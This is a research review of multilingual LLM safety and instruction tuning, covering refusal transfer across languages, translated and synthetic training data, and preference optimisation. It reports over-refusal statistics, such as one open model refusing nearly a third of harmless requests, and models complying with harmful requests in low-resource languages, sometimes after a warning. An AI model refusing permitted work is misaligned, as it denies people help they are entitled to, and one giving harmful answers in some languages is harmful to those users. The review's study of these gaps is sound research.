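SFT in all ten languages cut the harmful rate by 20 points in the higher group and by about 10 in the lower. Multiplying the two rates gives the number of refusals and harmful answers per 100 requests. In the lower group, refusals rose from about 5 to 8, while harmful answers stayed at about 20. In the higher group, refusals rose from about 8 to 16, and harmful answers fell from 25 to 22. Most answers in both groups were still irrelevant.

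RLHF, which started from the SFT model, lost more than two-fifths of the SFT gain in the higher group and three-quarters of it in the lower. The reward model was a likely cause. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in the higher group but only 49.4% of the time in the lower, about the 50% expected by chance. RLHF with such a reward model rewards Igbo answers almost at random. A technique meant to make reward models more consistent raised its accuracy only to 65.9% and 49.9%.

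Training in a single language gave the sharpest contrast. SFT on the English examples alone halved the harmful rate in English, from 86% to 43%, but SFT on the Kamba examples alone barely changed the rate in Kamba, from 74% to 75%.

### Whether pretraining was to blame

Shen and colleagues found that the two groups had nearly the same harmful rate before fine-tuning, so the gap opened during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning set had the same examples in every language, so a shortage of examples in Kamba or Igbo can't explain the gap. They conclude that the bottleneck lies in pretraining, which included too little text in these languages for the model to learn from the examples. The reward model started from the same LLaMA weights, so it would have had the same weakness.

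The argument has a gap, because the examples were equal in number but not necessarily in quality. A small translation model may produce good Spanish and poor Kamba. If it garbled the Kamba answers, SFT trained the model on nonsense, and the reward model had to choose between two garbled texts. The 49.4% accuracy would then reflect bad translation, and even a model that knew Kamba well might have scored no better. Translating the answers back into English for GPT-4 to judge could also have distorted the results. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this noise and say they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation.

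Shen and colleagues tested the pretraining explanation more directly with ALMA, a version of LLaMA-2 with continued pretraining on multilingual text that they say included low-resource languages. After the same SFT, ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points below ordinary LLaMA-2's in both groups (68.2% compared with 70.6% in the lower group, and 55.0% compared with 57.4% in the higher group). If missing text in the lower group were the main problem, the extra multilingual text should have helped that group more, so the result gives little support to the pretraining explanation. However, the test may have been too weak to show the effect, because the team identifies the low-resource text as Flores-200, a translation dataset with only a few thousand sentences per language.

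Meta's chat model is stronger evidence against the conclusion. It has the same pretraining as the model that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned, but its harmful rate in the lower group fell by 23.4 points, to 57.0%, while their own SFT reduced the rate by 9.8 points. Better or more extensive fine-tuning can therefore achieve much more with the same pretrained model, even in these languages. The gains also did not follow the amount of text in each language. The harmful rate fell by 30 points in Kamba and by 15 in Urdu, which has far more text, although each figure is based only on the relevant answers, about a third of the total. Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered.

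The relevant rate better fits the explanation that pretraining supplies the language and fine-tuning teaches behaviour. Meta's fine-tuning raised it from 33.0% to 90.8% in the higher-resource languages but only from 24.8% to 36.8% in the lower-resource ones. After fine-tuning, the model refused more often when it understood a request in Igbo or Hausa, but it still failed to understand most requests.

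The English-only run halved the rate of harmful output in English, but the French rate rose from 70% to 76%. French has plenty of text, so something other than scarcity can also stop safety training from transferring. All of this evidence comes from one small model, and larger or newer models might transfer better.

The conclusion has nevertheless spread. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) review 50 studies and report that several identify pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck. The first study they cite for this is by Shen and colleagues, so the review is only partly independent support. They add that new methods for transferring safety remain poorly validated in African languages. They also describe a 2025 study by Bibek Upadhayay and Vahid Behzadan in which fine-tuning a model on harmless data in a new language weakened its existing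 safety training. A team that adapts a model to Kamba may therefore have to repeat the safety training afterwards.

### What later safety training achieved

Later work found that the training method matters a great deal. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's preference for safe answers over unsafe ones in each language using the reward gap, which is the average log-probability per token of the safe answer minus that of the unsafe one. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gap was 1.58 in English, 0.05 in Swahili and 0.04 in Bengali. This means that, per token, the safe answer was on average about 4.9 times as probable as the unsafe one in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili.

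Their method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), trains the model to bring the gap in the other languages closer to the English one. Its loss is

loss = (β · gap_target − gap_English)² + penalty

where β is a scaling factor and the penalty keeps the model's internal handling of English from changing. DPO relies on the translated pairs to show which answer is better. MPO also uses the model's own behaviour in English to set how strong the preference should be, which makes it less sensitive to bad translations.

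The team trained the models on 100 English preference pairs and their translations into six other languages, 700 pairs in all. They then tested the models on MultiJail, a multilingual safety test, and counted any answer other than a meaningful refusal as a failure.

| Llama 3.1 8B | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| After DPO | 6.3% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
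| After MPO | 2.2% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

MPO cut failures in Swahili by more than two-thirds, using the same model and translated pairs as plain DPO. From the DPO results alone, a researcher might have concluded that Swahili was too scarce in pretraining for safety training to work. With MPO, average scores on general knowledge in the six other languages changed by less than a point. Failures fell less on Gemma 2, a Google model that was safer to begin with, from 14.6% to 7.9% in Swahili and from 20.3% to 16.5% in Bengali.

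A hundred pairs can't have taught the model Swahili. It must already have been able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Swahili, and the training connected that ability to the refusals it had learned in English. This supports the premise that fine-tuning draws out existing abilities, but it also shows that a language with limited text can still gain a lot, because the ability can come from English. The model must still have been trained on enough text in the language, and Swahili, with 3.5 billion tokens in the AfirkaLLM harvest, has far more than Kamba.

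Transfer from English can be strong even without examples in the target language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) uses DPO to restore refusals in versions of Llama 3.1 that had lost most of them, and compares training on English alone with training on a balanced set of 12 European languages. It classes Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as lower-resource, although all six have much more text than Igbo or Kamba.

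In these six languages, the larger, 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 68.7% of harmful requests before training. Training on English pairs alone cut that to 9.1%, and training on the balanced set cut it to 0.8%. The balanced set was twelve times as large, so language coverage may not account for the whole difference. With English pairs alone, Slovenian improved least and remained at 19.8%. The models had refused harmful requests before someone removed that behaviour, so the training may have restored it, which is easier than teaching it for the first time.

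The smaller, eight-billion-parameter model gave the opposite result. Training on English alone brought the average down to 3.3% in the six languages, while the balanced set brought it down only to 6.0%. But after English-only training, the small model often answered in the wrong language. The share of answers in the language of the question dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe, though it may be useless to someone who asked in Slovak. The small model could also learn to refuse in a language that it still wrote poorly. In the lower-resource languages, it scored higher for fluency and correctness on ordinary tasks when another model translated the request into English and the answer back.

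Training in one language at a time showed that refusal transferred better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. After training only on English pairs, the small model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the Latvian requests. After training only on Latvian pairs, the rate was slightly higher for Latvian, at 8.1%, and reached 35.0% for English. For a narrow behaviour such as refusal, training in the model's strongest language can therefore be more useful than training in the language to be improved.

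Research on models' internal activity points to the same conclusion. Researchers have identified patterns of this activity that accompany refusals. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that patterns from a language with good safety training carry over broadly to other languages, while patterns from languages in which the model seldom refuses do not work reliably in any language.

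The pretrained model still makes a difference. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), after safety training only in high-resource languages, Gemma 2 gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time on one multilingual test, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did so 5.9% of the time. On MultiJail, Qwen3-8B failed 23.4% of the time. Adding text in other languages made the transfer more stable. These results somewhat support Shen and colleagues' explanation, but the two models also differed in their earlier fine-tuning.

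In the broadest training experiment so far, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) held the pretrained model fixed and applied SFT, then DPO on the model's own answers. The safety training data covered 44 languages, and the tests covered up to 60. The rate of harmful responses from the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant fell from 21.5% to 4.3% after SFT and to 2.9% after DPO. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it fell from 15.9% to 1.7% after SFT, then rose slightly to 2.0% after DPO. Languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as the others, which strongly suggests that the models transferred a general behaviour across languages.

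The training that produced these gains also raised Olmo's refusal rate on harmless requests from 2.7% to 19.8% and lowered Llama's score on school mathematics from 84.0% to 68.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the ordinary instruction data in their training mix may explain some of the loss in mathematics. Their harmful rate includes only answers that comply with a harmful request, so an incoherent answer in a poorly supported language counts as safe. The average rate over 60 languages therefore can't show that the models understand all 60.

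### Whether current models still refuse unequally

The gap between languages now depends heavily on the developer. Neuwinger and colleagues compared leading open models on the same harmful requests and on similar but harmless ones. The columns for other languages show averages over up to 60 languages.

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, other languages | Harmless requests refused |
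|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo never failed in English but failed on more than an eighth of requests in other languages, so an English test would have missed the problem. Llama did worse in English than in other languages. Qwen and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had almost no gap, but GPT-OSS also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. The true share may be lower, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked. Qwen's results show that a model can refuse harmful requests in many languages without refusing everything.

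Automatic judges produced these figures. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test in which government AI institutes from several countries used human reviewers to assess two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. It covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. Safety in the other languages was slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. The gap also appeared in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese, so scarce text can't be its only cause. Invented or meaningless answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. In some languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful answer.

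The size of the gap is harder to determine in the strongest commercial models. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) states that large gaps in both ability and safety remained for languages outside a small dominant group. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, acknowledges that output quality varies by language and lists two multilingual tests, GMMLU and MILU, among its measures of capability. Such tests can show whether a model answers questions less accurately in some languages, but a model that does may still refuse harmful requests in those languages as reliably as in English.

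## Instruction tuning with few or translated examples

Few languages have a large instruction dataset written by their own speakers. The fourth premise of the argument for a data limit is that substitutes do not fully replace such a dataset. Developers rely mainly on two substitutes. The first is transfer, in which they train on English examples, perhaps with a few in other languages, and expect the model to follow requests in the remaining languages. The second is manufactured data, which translation software and language models produce in the target language.

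### How few examples are enough

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, tested transfer between languages on PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They took 4,640 English requests and answers and used Google Translate to translate them into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. For each language, they trained a reference model on the full set in that language. A larger PaLM 2 model compared the reference model's answers to 617 test requests with those of other models. A score of 50 in Finnish, for example, means a model did as well as the one trained entirely on Finnish.

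Every model trained in a single language could follow requests in the others to some extent. Even the Hindi-trained model, which had the lowest average, scored over 30 in nine of the other 11 languages. Replacing 40 English examples with examples spread over the 11 other languages, fewer than four in each, substantially raised the scores in those languages. A model trained on an even mixture of all 12 languages matched or beat the reference model in eight of them, although it had a twelfth as many examples in each language.

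Languages with no examples also benefited. The team trained models on one to six languages, keeping the total number of examples fixed, and tested them on Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, none of which were in the training set. The average score rose to nearly 50 with about four training languages, then levelled off.

These scores are relative, however. The two models in each comparison had the same pretraining, so if both write clumsy Swahili, the score can still be 50. Native speakers checked the reference models' answers only in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew. All the languages were among the 50 with the most text in PaLM 2's pretraining data, so the experiment can't show what happens in a language that hardly appears in that data.

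Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, included some languages with little training data. They used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose pretraining text was about 90% English. Their training set began as 3,200 English conversations, and they replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, then Russian, German, Chinese and French. GPT-3.5 rated answers to 300 translated prompts for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6, and any answer in the wrong language received a 1.

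Adding Spanish alone greatly improved scores in most languages, and scores levelled off with three training languages. Languages with no training examples and much less pretraining text than German or Chinese, such as Vietnamese, Finnish and Bulgarian, also improved. Bulgarian made up only 0.02% of Llama 2's two trillion pretraining tokens, but that is about 400 million tokens, more than 400 times what most languages in the AfirkaLLM harvest have.

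In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which had too little text to appear in Meta's published breakdown, scores stayed low however many languages the team added. Most of the answers were nonsense, although they looked convincing at first and language identification software classified them as the correct language. Kew and colleagues conclude that two or three training languages are enough, and that the main limit is the amount of target-language text in the pretraining data.

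Scores kept rising when the team divided a fixed total of 400 non-English examples among more languages. Adding examples without adding languages helped less.

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compared ways of using a fixed amount of computation for instruction tuning. They machine-translated Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written English instruction-response pairs, into Bulgarian, Czech, Chinese, German, Finnish, French, Russian and Spanish. With the same amount of computation, a team could train on the English set or on a mixture of the same size, with about 5,800 examples in each of the nine languages. GPT-3.5 scored each answer to 50 test questions from 1 to 3, or 0 if it was in the wrong language, so the maximum total was 150.

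Models trained only on English did reasonably well in Spanish and French but usually very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. The small mixture was much more reliable and sometimes matched a model trained on all 52,000 examples in the test language. It also beat the full multilingual set, nine times its size, in Bengali and Norwegian, neither of which had training examples. More instruction data can therefore reduce performance in languages the data doesn't include.

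These results depend partly on the training method. The team tested five models of about seven billion parameters in six languages, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Separate training for each language worked better in only two of these 30 comparisons, but it often worked better when the team updated all the weights of another series of models.

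Pretraining also made a difference. The developers of BLOOM, one of the five models, included Spanish and Chinese in its pretraining data but not Bulgarian or Russian. After training on the full set in all nine languages, BLOOM scored 122 in Spanish and 119.5 in Chinese, compared with 90.5 in Bulgarian and 93.5 in Russian. Useless answers in the right language would still have earned 50 points. So with tens of thousands of translated examples per language, BLOOM gave somewhat useful answers in Bulgarian and Russian, but they were clearly worse than its answers in Spanish and Chinese.

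### What transfers and what does not

A few examples in several languages mainly teach a model to treat a text as a request and to answer in the same language. After instruction tuning on English alone, Llama 2 often answered German questions in English. Adding a few hundred Spanish conversations to the tuning data largely corrected this in German too. Kew and colleagues suggest that the model learns a simple rule linking the language of the question to the language of the answer.

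Following this rule raises scores a lot, because their scoring gives a good answer in the wrong language the lowest possible mark. Part of the jump from one training language to two must therefore come from answering in the right language rather than from better content. The output language doesn't matter on multiple-choice questions about common sense or on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and adding training languages made little or no difference to those scores.

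PaLM 2 consistently answered in the language of the request, even after instruction tuning in only one other language. Shaham and colleagues attribute this to the model's more multilingual pretraining.

From Spanish examples, a model can learn to answer an Icelandic question in Icelandic, but it can't learn the vocabulary and fluency it needs to do so well. Kew and colleagues repeated their experiment with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was pretrained on more than seven times as much text as Llama 2. With the same small instruction sets, it did better in Greek and Hindi than a Llama 2 model almost nine times its size, while Icelandic remained weak. Because the instruction data was the same, it can't explain the improvement. The team suspects that Llama 3's pretraining text contained much more Greek and Hindi.

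Knowledge can also transfer when it shouldn't. In *MIDB*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained on translated Alpaca data that named Spanish as a popular second language in Greece. Spanish is a popular second language in the United States, and the team suspects the mistake came from the data's English origins.

### Newer tests of transfer

Later experiments confirm that small instruction sets can work, but also show more benefit from data in the target language. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model built for Finnish. On a test of instructions that software can check, a few hundred Finnish examples gave results close to those from ten times as many. The model still struggled with requests with several steps. Because Finnish has plenty of text, the result may not hold for a language with little text and few instruction examples.

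*Centurio* (2025) tested whether training on a few languages is enough for models that process images as well as text. The team kept half of the instruction data in English and divided the other half equally among a growing number of languages, up to about 100 in total. Including a language improved performance in that language and almost never hurt the others. Training on more languages also made the models better at answering in the right language, even for languages outside the training set, though including the language helped further. Kew and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding the target language usually brought no significant gain. The results may differ because *Centurio* includes many languages with little text.

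*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The team trained models in one of eleven languages at a time and tested them in the others. Transfer was strong between languages with large or moderate amounts of text. Swahili and Telugu benefited more from training in the language itself and less from training in other languages. English was often not the best language to train in for transfer. For two Qwen3 models, for example, the best transfer to Chinese came from training in Bengali.

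A team with few native examples can also mix languages within each example. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) draws lessons from work on Luxembourgish, including tests that placed a few worked examples in the prompt. Examples with instructions in English, French or German and answers in Luxembourgish gave better results than examples entirely in Luxembourgish. The tests did not involve changing the model's weights, so the result may not hold for fine-tuning. If it does, a small team could leave the instructions in a larger language and spend native speakers' time on the answers.

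### How developers manufacture examples

The simplest way to give a language its own examples is to translate both the requests and the answers, as was done with Alpaca. For Bactrian-X, a dataset from 2023, the developers translated only the requests. They took English requests from Alpaca and from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 examples written by people, and translated them into 51 other languages. A GPT model then wrote a new answer in each language. According to *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the developers argued that this avoids translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text. However, the answers are limited by the GPT model's command of the language, and the requests are still those of English users.

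In *MURI*, Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2025) take a text in the target language and generate a request that the text would answer. They call this method multilingual reverse instructions (MURI). One of their examples is a Bavarian passage about Perchtoldsdorf, an Austrian market town called Pädaschduaf in Bavarian.

1. Software selects the passage from Wikipedia or from CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web text.
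2. MADLAD-400, a translation model, puts the passage into English, which might begin "Perchtoldsdorf is a market town in the district of Mödling."
3. Mixtral-8×7B, a language model, reads the English and writes a matching request, such as "Describe the history of Perchtoldsdorf."
4. MADLAD-400 translates the request into Bavarian, giving "Beschreibn Sie die Geschichte von Pädaschduaf."

The software then pairs this request with the original Bavarian passage and discards the English versions. Filters remove duplicates, hateful content and pairs whose request and answer seem to be in different languages. They also remove requests containing "summarize" or "translate", because these often refer to a text that isn't included.

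The Bavarian pair still has faults. Bavarian has no standard spelling, and the translation model mixed Standard German words into the request. The passage also lost its population figure, so the sentence mentions inhabitants without a number.

The faulty request does less harm than a faulty answer would, because the loss usually covers only the answer. The model learns to write the Bavarian of the passage, even when the request is in odd Bavarian. Translating the whole pair puts errors in the answer too, so the model learns to write them.

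The method produced 1.7 million pairs in 194 languages. Native speakers of 13 languages rated 100 pairs each, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The requests averaged 0.94 for correct language and the answers 0.83, partly because web pages contain headers, footers and other clutter. The match between request and answer averaged 0.75, and was lowest in Korean, at 0.55. In Bavarian, 60% of the requests were not phrased as a question or instruction, compared with 9% on average. Bavarian was the only very small language among the 13, so these averages are weak evidence of the quality of pairs in other very small languages.

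It is also uncertain whether people wrote all of MURI's answers in small languages. CulturaX draws on mC4, where Katz and colleagues found many machine-translated Yiddish pages. CulturaX's extra cleaning may have removed some of this text, but a MURI answer taken from CulturaX could still be a translation.

Several newer projects use native text only as a starting point and have a model write both the instruction and the response in the target language. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which introduces a family of Romanian models, extracted topics from Romanian web pages and had GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, write requests and answers about them. The project did not try to verify the facts. *LuxIT* (2025) likewise builds Luxembourgish instructions from Luxembourgish texts. *Soro* (2026), which introduces a Tajik chatbot, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash authentic source material and had it write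 40,000 examples on culture and school subjects.

| Method | Source of the request | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Translated Alpaca | English request, translated | English answer, translated |
| Bactrian-X | English request, translated | Written by a model in the target language |
| MURI | Written by a model in English, translated | Existing text in the target language |
| *Neurograf v1* | Written by a model in Romanian | Written by a model in Romanian |
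| *Soro* | Written by a model in Tajik | Written by a model in Tajik |

### Translationese and inherited errors

Translationese includes simplified vocabulary, unusual word order and expressions that a native speaker wouldn't choose. When Kew and colleagues translated their test prompts with GPT-3.5, it rendered "bullet points" literally in Hindi, where a phrase meaning "important points" would have been more natural. In languages such as German and French, it mostly used formal and masculine forms. A model trained on many such sentences may learn to write this way.

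Translation can also spoil the task itself. *EuroAlpaca* (2026), a project to adapt instruction data for European languages, lists damage to language-dependent tasks among the risks of direct translation, along with translationese and knowledge that doesn't fit the language. For example, if the task is to correct a sentence's grammar, the translation software may remove the mistake. Liu and colleagues found a programming example where the software had translated the command "if", which would stop the code from working. A Japanese request for three common punctuation marks was paired with an answer that gave English ones.

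Translated datasets can contain errors from both the original data and the translation. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Google's translations of Alpaca had an average error rate of about 30% in five low-resource languages. Alpaca's English pairs also contain errors, because a model wrote them. If 10% of the English pairs were wrong and translation independently introduced errors into 30%, 63% would be correct (0.9 × 0.7).

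The software also tends to do worst in the languages where it is most needed. Köksal and colleagues scored MADLAD-400's translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the characters match those of a reference translation. They grouped the results by Joshi and colleagues' classes, where class 0 languages have virtually no data and class 4 languages have a lot of text.

| Direction | Class 0 | Class 4 |
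|---|---|---|
| Into English | 45.5 | 64.1 |
| From English | 28.8 | 58.8 |

Full translation depends on the weaker direction for the answers as well as the requests, whereas MURI uses it only for the requests.

Automatic filters catch some of these errors. *Kakugo* (2026), which trains small models in low-resource languages on data from a larger model, rejects translations with fewer than 0.75 times or more than 25 times as many tokens as the original. The upper limit is high because tokenizers often split words in these languages into many tokens. The filter can detect a translation that stops halfway, but not a complete translation with the wrong meaning.

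People can repair more, but the work takes a lot of labor. For *MIDB*, language experts spent over 485 person-days revising 36,800 pairs in 16 languages. Of the revisions, 52.7% adapted the content to local culture and usage, 24.4% corrected translation faults, and 22.9% improved the original content. The team then trained a model on these revisions to repair the rest of the translated Alpaca data.

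Liu and colleagues trained one set of models on the raw translations and another on the repaired ones. Human judges preferred the models trained on repaired translations in French, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Russian. Accuracy on questions about everyday life in different cultures also improved but stayed low, rising from 18.5% to 24.2% in Korean, from 18.7% to 22.0% in Greek and from 15.0% to 16.9% in Arabic. The best result was 28.5%, in Spanish. The repaired data could help a model write answers that suited the culture better, but it supplied few of the facts the model lacked.

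### Native and translated data compared

Chen, Yu and colleagues compared native and translated instructions. Their native data came from the Aya Dataset, with 3,854 examples in Spanish, 423 in Russian and 3,944 in Chinese. They matched each set with the same number of English Aya examples, translated by either Google Translate or Command R, a language model from Cohere. They trained eight models on each version, one language at a time, and tested them on material written in the target language and on material translated from English.

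The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, an Alibaba model from 2024. GPT-4 scored the open-ended answers, and their total can range from 50 to 250. The other scores range from 0 to 100.

| Test | Origin of the test | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about articles, Russian | Native | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| Exam questions, Chinese | Native | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
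| Finding an answer in a passage | Translated | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
| School mathematics | Translated | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Translated | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Open-ended questions | Translated | 187.5 | 137.2 | 132.7 |
| Open-ended questions | Native | 182.0 | 191.7 | 175.0 |

A team that used only the translated mathematics and multiple-choice tests would conclude that native data was hardly worth collecting, because answers are marked on a number or a letter and unnatural wording does not lower the score. A translated test may also favour a model trained on translations, because its questions share the training data's unnatural style and often its English-speaking point of view.

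But the origin of the test doesn't explain all the results. The passage test is a translation, yet it showed a large gap, probably because the model had to produce the exact words of the answer. The open-ended results are harder to explain, because the native data had its largest advantage on translated questions and no consistent advantage on native ones. That is the reverse of what one would expect if translating the test hid the difference. When a second judge, Command R+, scored the answers, there was little difference on either set. Chen, Yu and colleagues recommend using a range of tests, including ones written in the target language and ones that require the model to write.

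The gap may not come from translation alone, because the native and translated sets contained different requests by different people and may also have differed in subject, length or style. On writing tests, the gap was larger for models that scored higher with native data, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.81. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the native score is also used to calculate the gap.

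Changing the training settings sometimes closed the gap. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, so that each update changed the model less, Llama 2 scored about 33 on the Russian questions with each of the three kinds of data, better than before. The Qwen model in the table fell to between 22 and 23 with each kind, so its gap closed because it gained less from all of them. On the passage test, native data still gave clearly better results in most cases.

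Kew and colleagues found no significant difference when they replaced their native non-English examples with translations. However, at least two-thirds of their training set was always English, and they tested with translated prompts. Their experiment shows that translated examples are good enough to teach a model which language to answer in, but not that they are good enough to teach it to write well.

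Neither experiment settles the question for a language such as Wolof or Igbo, because Spanish, Russian and Chinese have good translation software and plenty of pretraining text. With worse software, the translated data would contain more errors. But a weaker model may also fail for so many other reasons that the difference between native and translated data is hard to detect.

### Where synthetic data has worked

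Defenders of synthetic data can reply that it need not match native data to be useful, and that large, filtered sets have already produced better multilingual models. One example is Aya-101, which Cohere's research lab released in 2024. Its developers fine-tuned mT5, a Google model pretrained on 101 languages, on about 25 million examples. Translated data made up 47.5% of the training mixture, and another 22.5% was written by a model and then translated.

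Köksal and colleagues compared Aya-101 with mT0, an earlier version of mT5 fine-tuned on language tasks in 46 languages, and with MURI-101, their own version of mT5. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in 31 languages, where guessing would score about 25%, Aya-101 averaged 37.3%, MURI-101 36.0% and mT0 31.5%. Aya-101 scored 40.1% in Dutch but only 32.1% in Telugu and 30.0% in Armenian. The test was machine-translated from English, and in the experiments of Chen, Yu and colleagues it did not distinguish models trained on native data from those trained on translated data. For written answers, another model rated MURI-101's better than mT0's in 59% of cases across 21 languages, and worse in 28%.

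The results were much weaker in a separate test of ten languages: Azerbaijani, Kazakh, Lao, Khmer, Welsh, Scottish Gaelic, Belarusian, Bulgarian, Slovenian and Slovak. For each language, the team trained mT5 on up to 15,000 examples from Aya's translated data, from MURI, or from both. Accuracy at sorting Bible verses by topic rose from 19.7% to 35.1% with the Aya data, 36.3% with MURI and 37.2% with both. The models' written answers beat human ones only 3.4%, 0.7% and 3.8% of the time, respectively.

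MURI's native answers thus did worse than translated ones on the writing test, although better writing was the reason for using them. Köksal and colleagues attribute this to the limits of mT5. Software also translated the answers into English before the judge saw them, so a Welsh answer, for example, could have been more natural than its rival without gaining any credit. Another possible reason is that even a well-written passage from a web page is often not a good reply to a question.

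The evidence for Tajik is more about the training data than the finished model. Native speakers checked several hundred of the *Soro* examples for facts, grammar, style and interference from other languages, and found few defects. The developers had already continued the model's pretraining on Tajik text, so it did not have to learn the language from the synthetic instructions. Good audit results also don't guarantee a better model, as indicated by the title of *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of synthetic data for low-resource African languages.

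*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* combines text from Google Translate with native and bilingual material. Two native speakers rated 50 sentences from Google Translate, and the team judged the translations imperfect but reliable enough to use. It does not regard them as a substitute for native text. The clearest evidence that repaired synthetic data improves written answers, as judged by people, still comes from French, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Russian, all of which have far more text than Wolof.

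## Preference optimisation across many languages

Public datasets of human preference comparisons cover few languages, so a team applying RLHF in Igbo, for example, would have little to train on. It might not need much, because many preferences have little to do with the language of the answer. A reply that addresses the question, completes any list it starts and avoids repetition is better in Turkish as well as in English. If a model can learn such preferences in a few languages and apply them in others, most languages will need few comparisons of their own. Experiments support this idea, but most of them were done in languages with plenty of text.

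### Separate training in 26 languages

*Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the first open project to try RLHF in many languages, ran the whole procedure separately in each of 26 languages besides English instead of relying on transfer between them. It used two open seven-billion-parameter models, BLOOM and Meta's first LLaMA. The languages were grouped by their share of the Common Crawl web archive. The eight high-resource languages, such as Russian and Vietnamese, each had more than 1% of the archive. The 11 medium-resource languages included Danish, Indonesian and Hindi. The seven low-resource languages, each with less than 0.1%, were Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada.

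ChatGPT took the place of human judges. For each language, the team worked through five steps.

1. ChatGPT translated 158,000 English instruction examples into the language. Alpaca supplied 52,000 of them, and the team generated the rest with Alpaca's method.
2. The team fine-tuned the model on the translated Alpaca examples.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each of 42,000 other instructions.
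4. ChatGPT translated these answers back into English and ranked them for correctness, coherence and naturalness.
5. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then used PPO to train the assistant against it on the remaining 64,000 instructions.

In the fourth step, ChatGPT translated a Telugu answer into English before marking it, so its mark for naturalness applied to its own English rather than to the Telugu. The rankings could therefore reward correct content but could hardly penalise clumsy Telugu.

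Lai and colleagues compared RLHF with instruction tuning on all 158,000 examples. The table gives BLOOM's average scores on school science questions, which ChatGPT translated from English.

| Language group | Before fine-tuning | Instruction tuning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 31.5 | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Medium-resource | 27.7 | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| Low-resource | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.6 |

Guessing would score about 25%, so BLOOM was close to chance in the low-resource group whatever the training, and the test can't show whether RLHF helped there. Results on a test of common sense are slightly clearer. RLHF scored 1.1 points above instruction tuning in the low-resource group (32.3 compared with 31.2) and 2.1 points above it in the high-resource group. Neither test requires the model to write anything, although preference optimisation mainly changes a model's writing.

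Newer multilingual models with instruction tuning alone, including Cohere's Aya 23, soon outperformed Okapi, as Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. This doesn't prove that Okapi's RLHF was useless, because the newer models also had different pretraining. Dang and colleagues suspected that Okapi's weak results came from the poor quality of its heavily translated data, though another possible explanation was that the standard methods work badly outside English.

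### Training in some languages and testing in others

Their experiment is still the fullest test of whether preferences transfer between languages. It started from Aya 23 8B, which Cohere had pretrained and instruction-tuned in 23 languages but had not yet trained on preferences. The languages range from English, Chinese and Spanish to Czech, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Persian, Turkish and Vietnamese. None of them has as little training text as Igbo or Kamba.

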